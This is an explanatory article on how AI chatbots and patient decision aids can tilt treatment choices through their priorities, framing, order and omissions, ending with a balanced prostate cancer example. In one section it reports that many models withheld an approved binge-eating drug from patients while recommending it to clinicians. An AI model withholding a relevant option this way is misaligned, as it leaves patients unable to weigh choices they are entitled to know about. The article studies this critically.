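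The exact percentages are fragile because they depend on which principles the researchers thought each option promoted or violated. When eight physicians scored the options again, any two of them agreed on only 59% of the scores. With the new scores, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle. The ranking of models by distance from the panel changed much less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centers. OpenAI, whose model was furthest from the panel, partly funded the study.

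A model's leanings can also change between versions. In July 2026 the researchers ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. Its share for autonomy roughly doubled to 12%, which helped put it just inside the physicians' range, and its usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 cases. It was also more consistent, giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 92% of cases, up from 80%.

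In many of these dilemmas, what a patient or family wants conflicts with what doctors think is good for the patient. But either of two breast operations can respect a woman's wishes, so a model's low weight on autonomy doesn't predict which one it would favor. It does raise doubt about whether the model would go along with her once she has said what she wants.

### Mentioning both sides, then choosing one

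The models' written replies look more balanced than their choices. To score the replies, Chandak and colleagues grouped the ethical principles in each case by the option each one supports. In the psychiatric case, beneficence and nonmaleficence support the hold, while autonomy and justice support discharge.

The coverage score is the share of each side's principles that the reply mentions, averaged over the two sides. A reply that discusses beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy but not justice scores ½(2/2 + 1/2) = 0.75. Coverage averaged 0.86 across all cases and models. The emphasis score is calculated the same way, but uses a scaled measure of how many of the reply's sentences discuss each principle instead of whether the reply mentions it. It averaged 0.61.

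The gap between the scores means a typical reply names most of the considerations on both sides but gives them unequal space. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may spend more words on the side they end up choosing. That is plausible, but the score for evenness can't confirm it, because it falls whichever side gets more space. The coverage figure may be somewhat too high, because the software that classified the sentences sometimes labeled routine follow-up plans as expressing a principle. Human reviewers judged about 86% of its labels correct.

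This kind of reply can mislead a patient even when every sentence in it is true. It reads as though the model has weighed both sides and found one better. She can't tell from it that a quarter of physicians might have chosen the other option. Research on framing has also found that giving some considerations more space can itself influence a patient's choice.

### Leanings on real patients

VALUEPRISM's cases are invented, but other researchers have given models real patients' records and compared the answers with a hospital team's decisions. In an earlier study, *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues used the records of 80 patients at a Berlin heart center. All had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors can replace the valve in open surgery or through a catheter. The hospital team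 had chosen the catheter for 56 patients and surgery for 24.

When the models read the original medical reports, nearly all of them recommended the catheter more often than the team had. Their agreement with the team was poor. The best model scored 0.22 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the models got short physician-written summaries and an extract from the guideline, the best score rose to 0.63 and the models leaned less toward the catheter.

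Most of these models, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, were already old when the study appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The result still helps interpret newer studies, because it shows that a model's leaning can come from how a record is written as well as from the model's own priorities.

Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, tested newer models on a choice that depends more on the patient, which is how to manage an unruptured intracranial aneurysm (a bulge in a brain artery that has not burst). About 0.5–1% of these aneurysms burst each year. Doctors can watch the aneurysm with regular scans, fill it with coils through a catheter, or clip it in open surgery. About 5% of catheter treatments cause complications, and about 14% of open operations lead to poor neurological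 outcomes. The patient chooses between a risk now and a smaller risk every year.

The researchers gave ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 identical written summaries of 67 patients whom an Australian hospital's specialist team had discussed in 2025, and asked each model five times. Only four summaries recorded any patient anxiety or preference, so the answers mostly show each model's default orientation, the option or level of treatment it leans toward when told nothing about the patient's preferences.

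Each model gave the same answer all five times in 81–84% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed on whether to treat or watch in 62 of the 67 cases, while Claude agreed with ChatGPT in 57 and with Gemini in 56. All three agreed in 54. Claude alone differed in 8 of the other 13 cases, and in 7 of those 8 it recommended watching while the other two recommended treatment.

The hospital team had recommended watching for 49 of the 67 patients. Each model matched the team's decision to treat or watch in 72–75% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini recommended treatment significantly more often than the team, while Claude's disagreements with the team did not clearly lean toward either treating or watching.

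In ten cases, all three models recommended treatment and the team chose to watch. In every one, the team knew something important that the summary left out, such as one woman's dementia, or one man's severe artery disease and heart muscle disease. The models might have agreed with the team if they had known this, so it would be a mistake to conclude that ChatGPT and Gemini overtreat.

The team's decisions are also open to dispute. A published scoring system for these aneurysms gave a definite recommendation for 40 of the patients and favored treatment for 21 of them, while the team treated only 13. The models agreed with the scoring system about as often as with the team.

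The most relevant cases here are the 18 equivocal ones, where the scoring system favored neither course, because they are closest to a toss-up. The team recommended watching in 83% of these cases, and the models did so in 72–78%. The models' leaning toward treatment came mainly from patients with clear-cut scores, so this study is weak evidence that models favor treatment when the options are closely balanced.

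The comparison between models is more reliable because they all read the same summaries, so missing information can't explain why Gemini recommended treatment significantly more often than Claude. For about one patient in five, the advice depended on the model. Narayan and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that published research on aneurysms is weighted toward procedures, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

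### Advice that depends on who is asking

A single model can also lean in different directions. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no known condition that explains it. Growth hormone might add a little to his height but would require two years of daily injections. The boy might think even a possible extra two centimeters is worth it, while his doctor might weigh the small likely gain against the rare side effects, and his insurer might have yet another view. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the identical case three times, telling it to take the perspective of the treating physician, then the insurance company, then the parents, and it took on each role.

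This demonstration used one case and a model that is now old, so it can't show how often or how much a role changes advice. It does show that whoever writes a model's instructions can change the values behind its advice, and a patient using a chatbot supplied by an insurer or a hospital may never see those instructions. People also shape a model's default values. Yu and colleagues point out that OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early LLM, with the help of only about 40 contractors, whose judgments of good and bad answers shaped how it behaved.

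Models' advice can change with the audience even when nobody assigns a role. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues wrote each of 19 mental health cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They collected 35,055 replies from 41 models. They set no correct answers, partly because experts disagree about which treatments are appropriate.

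The advice varied with who was asking, most of all for binge-eating disorder. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for this condition. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models included the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% of replies to caregivers and 18% of replies to patients. Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended it to the clinician all three times and never to the patient. When the question was specifically about medication, the figures were much closer, at 91%, 83% and 79%.

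The models seemed to rate lisdexamfetamine as suitable for patients even when they did not recommend it. In a separate task, many of the same models rated possible treatments for each case from −3 to +3. Twenty of these had never recommended the drug to patients when asked the open question, yet they gave it an average rating of +2.2 in the patient's version of the case, slightly higher than in the clinician's.

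Part of the difference may come from how often the question named the diagnosis, rather than from who was asking. The clinician versions always named it, while the patient versions named it for only 7 of the 17 conditions and the caregiver versions for 6. It is reasonable for a model to hold back when it is given only symptoms. The high ratings suggest that the models could identify the drug as suitable from the patient's own words, though being given the drug's name would have helped.

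Models also have good reason to be cautious about lisdexamfetamine, which carries significant risks for people with anorexia or bulimia, conditions that a few typed lines may not be enough to rule out. But a patient can't weigh an option she has never heard of. A model could mention the drug, explain the danger and tell her to see a doctor. Instead, many left it out unless the patient asked about medication.

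### Is a consistent model worse than one opinionated doctor?

Patients have always had opinionated doctors, so an opinionated model may be no worse. VALUEPRISM gives this argument some support, finding that eight of the twelve models had priorities within the range of the physicians' and that 11 of the 25 physicians had clearly uneven priorities of their own. Making a model's answers vary as much as the panel's would not help. If the panel split 18–7 and the model gave the minority answer 28% of the time, it would give identical patients different advice at random, without learning anything about what either of them wants.

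A model that always recommends the same option can fit patients' preferences more often, on average, than doctors who disagree with each other. Suppose that 72% of well-informed patients would want option A and 28% would want option B, that doctors' opinions split the same way, and that doctors ignore what patients want. A patient who sees a random doctor would then get advice that fits her about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), while a model that always recommends A would fit 72% of patients.

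By the same arithmetic, if the model favors B, everyone who relies on it gets advice that fits only 28% of patients. If it favors A, its advice fails the patients who would want B. With doctors, bad matches are spread across both groups, and a patient who dislikes the advice can get another opinion. If she consults two doctors drawn from a panel split 18–7, the chance that at least one recommends the minority option is 1 − (18/25 × 17/24) = 49%, but asking the same model twice will rarely produce a different answer.

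She could ask a different model, since models' priorities differ. Chandak and colleagues found about as much variety among the models' profiles as among the physicians', so they saw no sign that the whole market has converged on one set of values. But this variety helps only people who consult more than one model, and someone using the assistant built into a hospital's website has just one. Two models are also more likely to agree than two physicians. Pairs of models picked the same option in 60–92% of the VALUEPRISM cases, compared with 38–82% for pairs of physicians.

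On some questions, different models do seem to give the same answer. When Flathers and colleagues asked for apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two widely downloaded wellness apps, for all 19 cases. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the apps appear often in the models' training data or for some other reason.

So the reply answers the claim that these models are more biased than doctors, which the evidence mostly doesn't support, but it doesn't justify making one model the default adviser for many people. An update could also change the advice for all of them at once, as happened to GPT's recommendations in 6 of 50 cases within about six months.

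One proposed remedy is to consult several models with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues discuss this approach and warn that choosing the models and deciding how to count their votes are themselves value judgments. In the seven cases in the aneurysm study where Claude alone recommended watching, a majority vote would have produced a recommendation for treatment. Reporting the split would have shown the patient that the models disagreed, which she would need to know before deciding which risk she preferred to take.

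## How can the way options are shown rank them?

Implicit ranking occurs when a reply favors one treatment through order, wording, detail or emphasis without stating a recommendation.

In the earlier worked example, surgery relieves symptoms in 90 of 100 patients and leaves 10 with lasting harm, while conservative care relieves 60 and harms 1. Each line below would tilt a reply toward surgery in a different way.

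| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | The reply covers the harms of surgery first and its benefits last |
| Named default | "Surgery is the usual treatment, though you could hold off" |
| Gain or loss wording | "90 of 100 patients have no lasting harm", instead of "10 of 100 do" |
| Relative risk | "Surgery cuts the chance of continuing symptoms by 75%" |
| Unequal detail | Three paragraphs on surgery and one line on conservative care |
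| Missing option | "You can have surgery or injections", with no mention of waiting |
| Numbers for one option | "Surgery relieves 90 of 100 patients. Conservative care helps some people" |

### Order

In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer a decision aid about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent a first breast cancer, and varied parts of the aid at random. Women who read about the drug's risks first thought more favorably of it than women who read about its benefits first. This finding, in the first line of the table, may look backwards because people who want to promote a treatment usually start with its benefits. The information the women read last seems to have counted for more. The trial measured their opinion of the drug, not whether they took it.

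The order effect disappeared among women who also got information about competing risks to their health. That information may have given them something to compare the tamoxifen figures with, so they relied less on whichever figure they had just read.

Some developers choose the order deliberately. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine such aids, describes a Chinese manual that helps families decide about thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves the clot causing a stroke but can also cause bleeding in the brain. The manual puts the good outcomes on its front pages and leaves risks and costs for the end. An evaluation of the manual in 94 patients measured how many agreed to the treatment. The tamoxifen result suggests that this order could backfire, but a family with minutes to decide may not read to the end.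 Persuasion is also easier to defend in a stroke, where delay destroys brain tissue, than in a choice between two breast operations.

### A named default

Calling one treatment "usual" or "standard" suggests that the question is settled for most people and that any other choice is an exception. The experiments on order and gain-loss wording did not test this directly, and the closest evidence concerns the names of treatments. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 outpatients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw the treatments' names and others saw only the outcome figures. Surgery was considerably more attractive when it was named.

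They evidently had beliefs about surgery that were not based on the figures alone. Those beliefs may have been sensible, but a reply that calls surgery the usual treatment would also endorse it.

### Gain or loss wording

The same experiment is best known for comparing survival figures with mortality figures. Some participants read that of 100 people having surgery, 10 died during treatment, 32 had died by one year and 66 by five years, and that for radiation the figures were 0, 23 and 78. Others read the matching numbers of survivors (90, 68 and 34 for surgery, and 100, 77 and 22 for radiation). Surgery had more deaths by one year but fewer by five years.

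Macchi and Zulato (2021) report in *Numbers do not add up!* that 75% of participants in McNeil and colleagues' study chose surgery when shown survival figures, and 58% when shown mortality figures. Patients, students and physicians all shifted in the same direction. McNeil and colleagues thought the gap between 0 and 10 deaths feels bigger than the gap between 100 and 90 survivors.

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many readers had misunderstood the mortality version. It gives running totals of deaths, and a reader who takes them for separate groups will add 10, 32 and 66 and get 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients, against 101 for radiation. Surgery then looks worse in the long run as well as at the start. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with the survivor figures, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the earlier 90.

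They ran three experiments with Italian participants. In the first, 150 students read the original wording, and 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version against 20.0% in the mortality version. Medical and statistics students shifted too. In the second, half of 180 students read the original wording, and 64.4% chose surgery in the survival version against 22.2% in the mortality version. For the other half, the mortality version said that 10 would die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. In that half, the shares choosing surgery were nearly the same, at 73.3% in the survival version and 71.1% in the mortality version.

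The third experiment gave 430 people mortality figures only. Of those who read running totals, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% of those who read the "more" version. Among the people who read running totals, 51.8% thought the numbers were wrong. Of those who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45.3% cited its long-term benefit, although surgery had better five-year survival.

So misreading probably explains much of the effect in the lung cancer problem, but it may not explain all of it. The "more" version in the second experiment had only 45 people per wording, so the difference has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and a remaining gap as large as the original 17 points could have gone unnoticed. Writers can prevent this misreading by giving the number of deaths in each period instead of running totals.

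### Relative or absolute risk

A relative risk compares one chance with another, and an absolute risk gives the chance itself. Choosing between them can make either treatment in the worked example look better, even when every figure is accurate. A writer who prefers surgery can say that it cuts the chance of continuing symptoms by 75% (from 40 in 100 to 10 in 100) and adds 9 percentage points to the risk of lasting harm. A writer who prefers conservative care can say that surgery makes lasting harm ten times as likely and relieves only 30 more patients in 100.

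I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), a news report for physicians, describes research in which a treatment looked most beneficial when its effect was given as a relative reduction in deaths and least beneficial when it was given as an absolute survival rate. People decided most accurately when given absolute mortality, absolute survival and the relative reduction together. Doctors were as prone to the effect as patients, so a doctor who reads an LLM's summary before passing it on cannot be relied on to catch this kind of slant.

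### Missing detail, options and numbers

LLM replies often give the two sides unequal space, as in the VALUEPRISM test. Some leave out an option, as happened with the drug for binge-eating disorder.

Decision aids written by people have the same faults. International standards, quoted in *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template*, require developers to show the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, including with "similar fonts, order, and display of statistical information". In *Patient decision aids*, Gheondea-Eladi (2019) evaluated 19 of 20 aids drawn at random from a list of those that had met the standards. Twelve left out at least one option or outcome that the patient would need to consider. Several grouped quite different choices under a single "do not take it" heading, so a patient reading one can't compare waiting and watching with, say, trying something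 else first.

Some aids also gave unequal amounts of information about the options, or gave facts that could not be compared. Others did not distinguish "nobody has studied this" from "this has a known bad effect". Twelve is a rough count, because one researcher judged the aids using criteria partly drawn from the aids themselves. Even a much lower count would mean that approval doesn't guarantee a complete set of options.

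Gheondea-Eladi also warns against giving expected frequencies for a treatment but none for going without it. The worked example shows how much one missing number can matter. Suppose a patient learns that surgery relieves 90 of 100 people and that some others "manage without", and she assumes that conservative care relieves almost nobody. If relief is worth 1 and lasting harm costs her c, surgery's lead in her mind is

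(0.90 − 0.10c) − (0 − 0.01c) = 0.90 − 0.09c

This reaches zero at c = 10, or at about 3.3 with the real figure of 60% for conservative care. Every patient who thinks the harm is between 3.3 and 10 times as important as the relief would choose surgery because of the missing number. An AI-based aid for knee surgery that predicts results only for the operation also leaves patients to guess the results of not having it.

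Nearly all these experiments asked people about imagined choices or opinions, but *Decreased use of adjuvant breast cancer therapy*, a randomized trial with 386 breast cancer patients, measured real choices. Some of the women got an ordinary pamphlet about adjuvant therapy (further treatment after surgery), and the others got a decision aid based on their own case. Among women with less severe tumors, 87% of the pamphlet group (33 of 38) chose the further treatment, compared with 58% of the decision aid group (35 of 60). The aid differed from the pamphlet in both information and wording, so the trial can't separate their effects. But it shows that what a patient reads can change her treatment, and that the change can be large where the treatment offers little benefit.

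### When the wording comes from the patient

An LLM's reply depends partly on how the patient words the question, whereas a booklet has the same wording for everyone. The patient may have picked up her wording from a leaflet, a relative or a worried surgeon.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with FrameBench-HPS, a set of 240 invented decisions divided equally among healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each prompt describes something a person is considering, gives one probability and asks what to do. For example, the gain version of a medical prompt gives a 60% chance that a treatment will lead to a positive health outcome, while the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each decision appears with four chances of success, from 20% to 80%. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

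The answer differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of 6,644 matched comparisons, but it flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change, in 1,301 comparisons, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In another 681, "yes" under gain wording became "uncertain" under loss wording. These two changes, both toward more cautious advice under loss wording, make up 92% of the differences.

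Outright reversals are rare, but shifts away from "uncertain" are also a concern. When a choice depends on the patient's values, "uncertain" can be the best answer because it leaves room to ask her what matters. Describing the same odds as a loss replaced that answer with advice against going ahead in the 1,301 comparisons, and describing them as a gain replaced it with advice in favor in the 681.

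This may also explain why rewording made little difference in VALUEPRISM. Its main test required the model to pick an option, so it could not show a shift into or out of "uncertain".

GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63.3% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 33.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8% and Qwen3-VL in 21.6%. Models also rated the proposed action as riskier under loss wording, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%.

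It is unclear how far this applies to medicine. Zhang and colleagues report results by model and by probability but not by domain, so the rate for healthcare alone is unknown. Their prompts also concern a single action, not a choice between treatments. In their sample medical prompt, the person is considering a treatment "recommended by my doctor" for a chronic condition. The prompt presents this treatment as the default, mentions no alternative and gives a probability only for the treatment. Both versions of the prompt therefore contain three of the routes in the table, and either version gives a model good reason to be uncertain.

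### Restating both probabilities

To check whether the changes were just random variation, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the decisions in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on each of three models. Replies differed 7.1% of the time when the prompt was identical and 34.3% of the time between the gain and loss versions.

They then tried two remedies on the same 32 decisions. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt, a 60% chance that the outcome will be positive and a 40% chance that it won't, reduced the rate to 6.7%.

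The second remedy was almost bound to work, because it turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence. The remaining 6.7% is roughly what the models produce when they answer the same prompt repeatedly. The remedy is still useful, since software can apply it before the model reads the question, and it worked much better than asking the model to be careful. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that making the answers consistent doesn't show that they are good. Their standard sentence always puts the good outcome first, and they did not test the reverse order.

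### Questions that already lean one way

Many patients will ask whether a treatment works without mentioning a probability. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", or "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" They filled in treatments and conditions from Cochrane reviews, which pool evidence from clinical trials, and gave eight models both versions with the same trial summaries. Across 6,614 pairs, another model judged whether the two replies drew the same conclusion from the trials.

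Replies to opposite wordings agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked a model the same positively worded question twice. Opposite wording therefore reduced agreement by about four percentage points, but much of the disagreement had nothing to do with wording. The effect was no larger with plain language than with technical language.

The gap widened to nearly eight points (70.7% against 78.4%) in four-turn conversations. In the positive version, the patient asks how effective the treatment is, mentions a friend who did well on it, asks for confirmation that it is safe, and thanks the model for recommending it. In the negative version, each turn is unfavorable to the treatment. The friend's experience is new information, not only new wording, but one person's experience shouldn't change the model's account of what a set of trials found.

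The effect is much smaller than in FrameBench-HPS, for at least two possible reasons. The models were given the trial summaries, which may have made their answers more consistent. The researchers also compared the replies' conclusions about the evidence, while FrameBench-HPS compared advice, and wording may affect a model's advice more than its interpretation of a trial. Neither study was designed to separate these explanations.

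### Does more information reduce framing?

If the trial summaries helped, giving a model more to read should weaken the effect of wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using four scenarios about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the model chose between saving a third of what was at risk for certain and gambling on saving all of it. Before choosing, it either got no cards or could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and side effects.

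Without cards, the six models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when outcomes were worded as losses rather than gains. The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, but it was reliably within ten points in only two. For GPT-4.1, it shrank from 62 points without cards to 4 with four cards. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 60 points to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four.

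Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because most of the cards counted against the gamble and may have pushed models toward the certain option without making them less sensitive to wording. The researchers also tested 198 students, who showed a 19-point gap when they opened no cards or one card and no clear gap when they opened more. But the students decided how many cards to open and always saw the gain scenarios first, so this can't show that reading more protects people from the influence of wording.

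All six models answered without a reasoning step, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite other work in which reasoning models were largely unaffected by this kind of wording. That finding may not hold when models give advice. Qwen3-VL, which writes out its reasoning, changed its answer least often in FrameBench-HPS, but still did so in more than a fifth of comparisons.

### From the patient's words to the patient's choice

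These effects could compound. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that a drug fails in 40 of 100 patients, and she types this into a chatbot. The model is more likely to advise against the drug than if she had written that it works in 60 of 100, and its reply will probably sound more alarming. Zhang and colleagues had three raters score 140 pairs of replies on a five-point scale without knowing which wording had produced them. The raters gave replies to loss wording higher scores for how risky the action sounded (3.51 against 3.24) and for how directly they told the person what to do (3.55 against 3.23).

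The woman then asks an even more negative question about the drug, such as whether it is dangerous. In the four-turn conversations, the gap between positive and negative wording generally grew with each such question. She may end up believing she has a second opinion when the model has mostly repeated her doctor's emphasis.

Nobody appears to have measured this whole chain. The studies of models examined only the replies, and the three raters had computer science backgrounds and no decision to make. The studies of human readers recorded opinions or choices, but researchers, not models, wrote the text. A full test would randomly assign patients to be told the same odds as gains or as losses, let them question a model in their own words, and record what they chose. It would also need a group that got the same information without a model.

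The model might not make the wording's effect on patients worse, because an influence usually weakens as it passes through several steps. If loss wording changed the advice for 27 of 100 patients (roughly the difference between 34.3% and 7.1%) and half of them followed the changed advice, 13 or 14 choices would change. The doctor's original wording also affects the patient directly, whether or not she uses a chatbot. A model that stated both probabilities, for taking the drug and for going without it, could leave her less swayed by that wording than she was before she asked.

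## What does a balanced presentation look like?

Developers of decision aids faced the problem of slanted information long before patients could ask an LLM, and they have written standards for avoiding it. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, a group of researchers, has worked since 2003 on what a good aid should contain. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, list balanced information and the communication of probabilities among the group's 11 core topics.

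### The IPDAS criteria

The current criteria came from a vote. According to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, 101 people with experience in the field voted on 47 possible items, and 87 voted in a second round. They judged how badly an aid could bias a patient's decision if a given item were missing or poorly done. A panel of 11 experts then sorted the 44 remaining items into three groups.

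To count as a decision aid, a tool must meet all six qualifying criteria. It must describe the health condition, state the decision, describe the options, give the good features of each, give the bad features of each, and convey what it is like to live with the consequences.

The ten certification criteria guard against harmful bias, and four of them apply only to tests and screening. The other six require an aid to show good and bad features in equal detail, cite its evidence, give its publication date, explain how often its developers update it, state how uncertain the probabilities are, and disclose who paid for it. *Updated Decision Aid Enabling Women to Choose* explains that raters score each item from 1 to 4 and that an aid needs at least 3 on every certification criterion. The remaining 28 are quality criteria, which an aid can miss and still pass. Several concern probabilities, such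 as using the same time period and denominator for every option where feasible.

Balance therefore depends mainly on five of the required items: the list of options, their good features, their bad features, equal detail and uncertainty. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, reviewed 40 articles to define balance. They defined a balanced presentation as one that is complete and unbiased in both content and format. Format matters, they argue, because people facing hard trade-offs tend to save effort by relying on cues such as layout. People also tend to ignore missing information instead of wondering about it.

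*Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (Lewis, Goge and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the qualifying criteria that explicitly includes "wait and see" where relevant. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* (Berghold, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared five aids for high blood pressure that all met the qualifying criteria, but only one listed doing nothing as an option.

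### Option grids and icon arrays

An option grid is a short table with a column for each option and a row for each outcome. A reader can look back and forth between treatments, so their order matters less, and an empty cell makes a missing fact obvious.

Some evidence suggests that grids look fairer to patients. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies in which at least ten users had rated an aid's balance. In the six studies of aids with a side-by-side display, 71% to 96% of users called the aid completely balanced. In the other four, 16% to 57% did, though it was unclear from two of those reports whether the aid had such a display. Users were not randomized to a grid or plain text, so other differences between the aids may explain the gap. The aids covered different decisions, and careful developers may be more likely to use tables. Users may also rate an aid as balanced without noticing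 that it leaves out an option.

A poor aid can also include a grid. All five blood pressure aids had one, but their total IPDAS scores ranged from 49 to 87 out of 116. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* notes that the standards leave the design of the comparison fairly open, and the template's own table took several rounds of feedback to get right.

An icon array is a picture of 100 small figures, with a different color for people who have a given outcome. Two arrays side by side use the same denominator, and each shows both the people affected and the people spared. This has much the same effect as stating both the chance of having the outcome and the chance of avoiding it.

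It is hard to isolate the benefit of a picture in the stroke aids that Li and colleagues reviewed. One hospital put an icon array in a five-minute video about thrombolysis. Treatment became faster and more common, but the study had only 32 patients, and the staff reorganized their workflow at the same time. Faster treatment also doesn't show that the video was balanced. Arrays and charts can be as selective as prose. Li and colleagues criticize one chart, which shows the outcomes of 100 patients with and without the drug, for overstating the risk of bleeding and leaving out recovery of brain function.

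### Steps for a conversational system

IPDAS developers wrote the standards mainly for static booklets and web pages. A chatbot presents information one message at a time, so order may matter more, and a patient can stop reading at any point. The standards translate into a conversation roughly as follows.

1. Say that there is a choice before describing any treatment.
2. List every reasonable option in the same message, including doing nothing for now.
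3. Give the same outcomes for every option, over the same period and out of the same number of people. Where nobody has measured an outcome for one option, say so in the place where the figure would go.
4. Mark how uncertain each figure is, and separate "the studies disagree" from "nobody has studied this".
5. Ask the patient which outcome to compare first, then give the figures for all the options on that outcome before moving to the next.

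The first four steps follow from IPDAS. The fifth is an inference from the order effect that Ubel and colleagues found with tamoxifen. It doesn't remove the effect, since a man who asks first about survival will get a different first impression from one who asks first about the cancer spreading, but it makes the order reflect his concerns rather than the developer's. Because he may leave after one answer, the system should send the full grid early and use the conversation to explore it.

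### A worked example: localized prostate cancer

Suppose a 62-year-old man learns from a routine blood test and biopsy that he has cancer confined to the prostate. He asks a chatbot what to do and gets this invented answer:

> Because your doctor found the cancer early, it is curable. Surgery to remove the prostate is the standard treatment, and it halves the risk of the cancer spreading. Some men have temporary side effects such as leaking urine. Radiotherapy is an alternative if you can't have surgery, and some men decide to hold off.

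The best source for a fairer version is ProtecT, a British trial whose 15-year results appear in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023). Between 1999 and 2009, the trial team tested men aged 50 to 69 for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that can signal prostate cancer. They randomly assigned 545 men with localized cancer to active monitoring, 553 to surgery and 545 to radiotherapy. Monitoring meant regular PSA tests, with a review if the level rose by at least half within a year or if the man or his doctor was worried.

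Hamdy and colleagues give no percentages for side effects. Those come from a companion paper by Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2023), which covers years 7 to 12. A rewritten answer could read:

> You have more than one reasonable choice, and the best one depends on what matters most to you. You could have active monitoring, which means regular blood tests and checkups, with treatment only if the cancer seems to be growing. You could have surgery to remove the prostate, or radiotherapy with 3 to 6 months of hormone drugs. You can take time to decide. A British trial compared these options in 1,643 men. After about 15 years, around 3 in every 100 had died of prostate cancer, whichever group they were in. There could still be a small difference, because compared with monitoring, surgery might mean anything from 2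 fewer deaths per 100 men to 1 more. The cancer spread more often in the monitoring group, and side effects differed between the options. Doctors diagnosed these men between 1999 and 2009, and scans and monitoring have changed since then, so your chances may be different. The table gives the main results. Would you like to start with the cancer spreading, leaking urine, sex, or something else?

| Out of every 100 men in each group | Active monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
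|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (about 15 years) | about 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Died of any cause (about 15 years) | about 22 | about 22 | about 22 |
| Cancer spread (about 15 years) | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy at some point (about 15 years) | 61 | 90 | 92 |
| Wore pads for leaking urine (years 7–12) | 9–11 | 18–24 | 3–8 |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30 | 18 | 27 |
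| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 12) | 13–17 | 13–17 | 13–17 |
| Leaked stool at least once a week (year 12) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Got up to urinate at least twice a night (year 12) | 47 | 34 | 48 |

The first answer is right that surgery roughly halved the rate of spread, from 9.4% to 4.7%. But it leaves out that this is a difference of about 5 men in 100, and that deaths from prostate cancer did not clearly differ after 15 years. It is wrong to call the side effects temporary for many men, since 24% of the surgery group were wearing pads at year 12. The words "standard", "alternative" and "hold off" also imply a ranking of the options.

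The row for prostate cancer deaths shows why rounded figures can be fairer than precise ones. The raw counts were 17 deaths with monitoring (3.1%), 12 with surgery (2.2%) and 16 with radiotherapy (2.9%), which makes surgery look best. But some men had been in the trial for up to 21 years, and 7 of the 16 deaths in the radiotherapy group came after year 15. Hamdy and colleagues' estimates for exactly 15 years are 3.4% with monitoring, 2.8% with surgery and 2.3% with radiotherapy, which makes radiotherapy look best. The differences were well within what chance could produce (p = 0.53), so neither set of figures justifies a reply that ranks the treatments.

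The sentence about 2 fewer deaths or 1 more comes from the trial's uncertainty range, which puts the death rate with surgery between 0.31 and 1.39 times the rate with monitoring. Applied to the 3.1% death rate in the monitoring group, that gives 1.0 to 4.3 deaths per 100 men.

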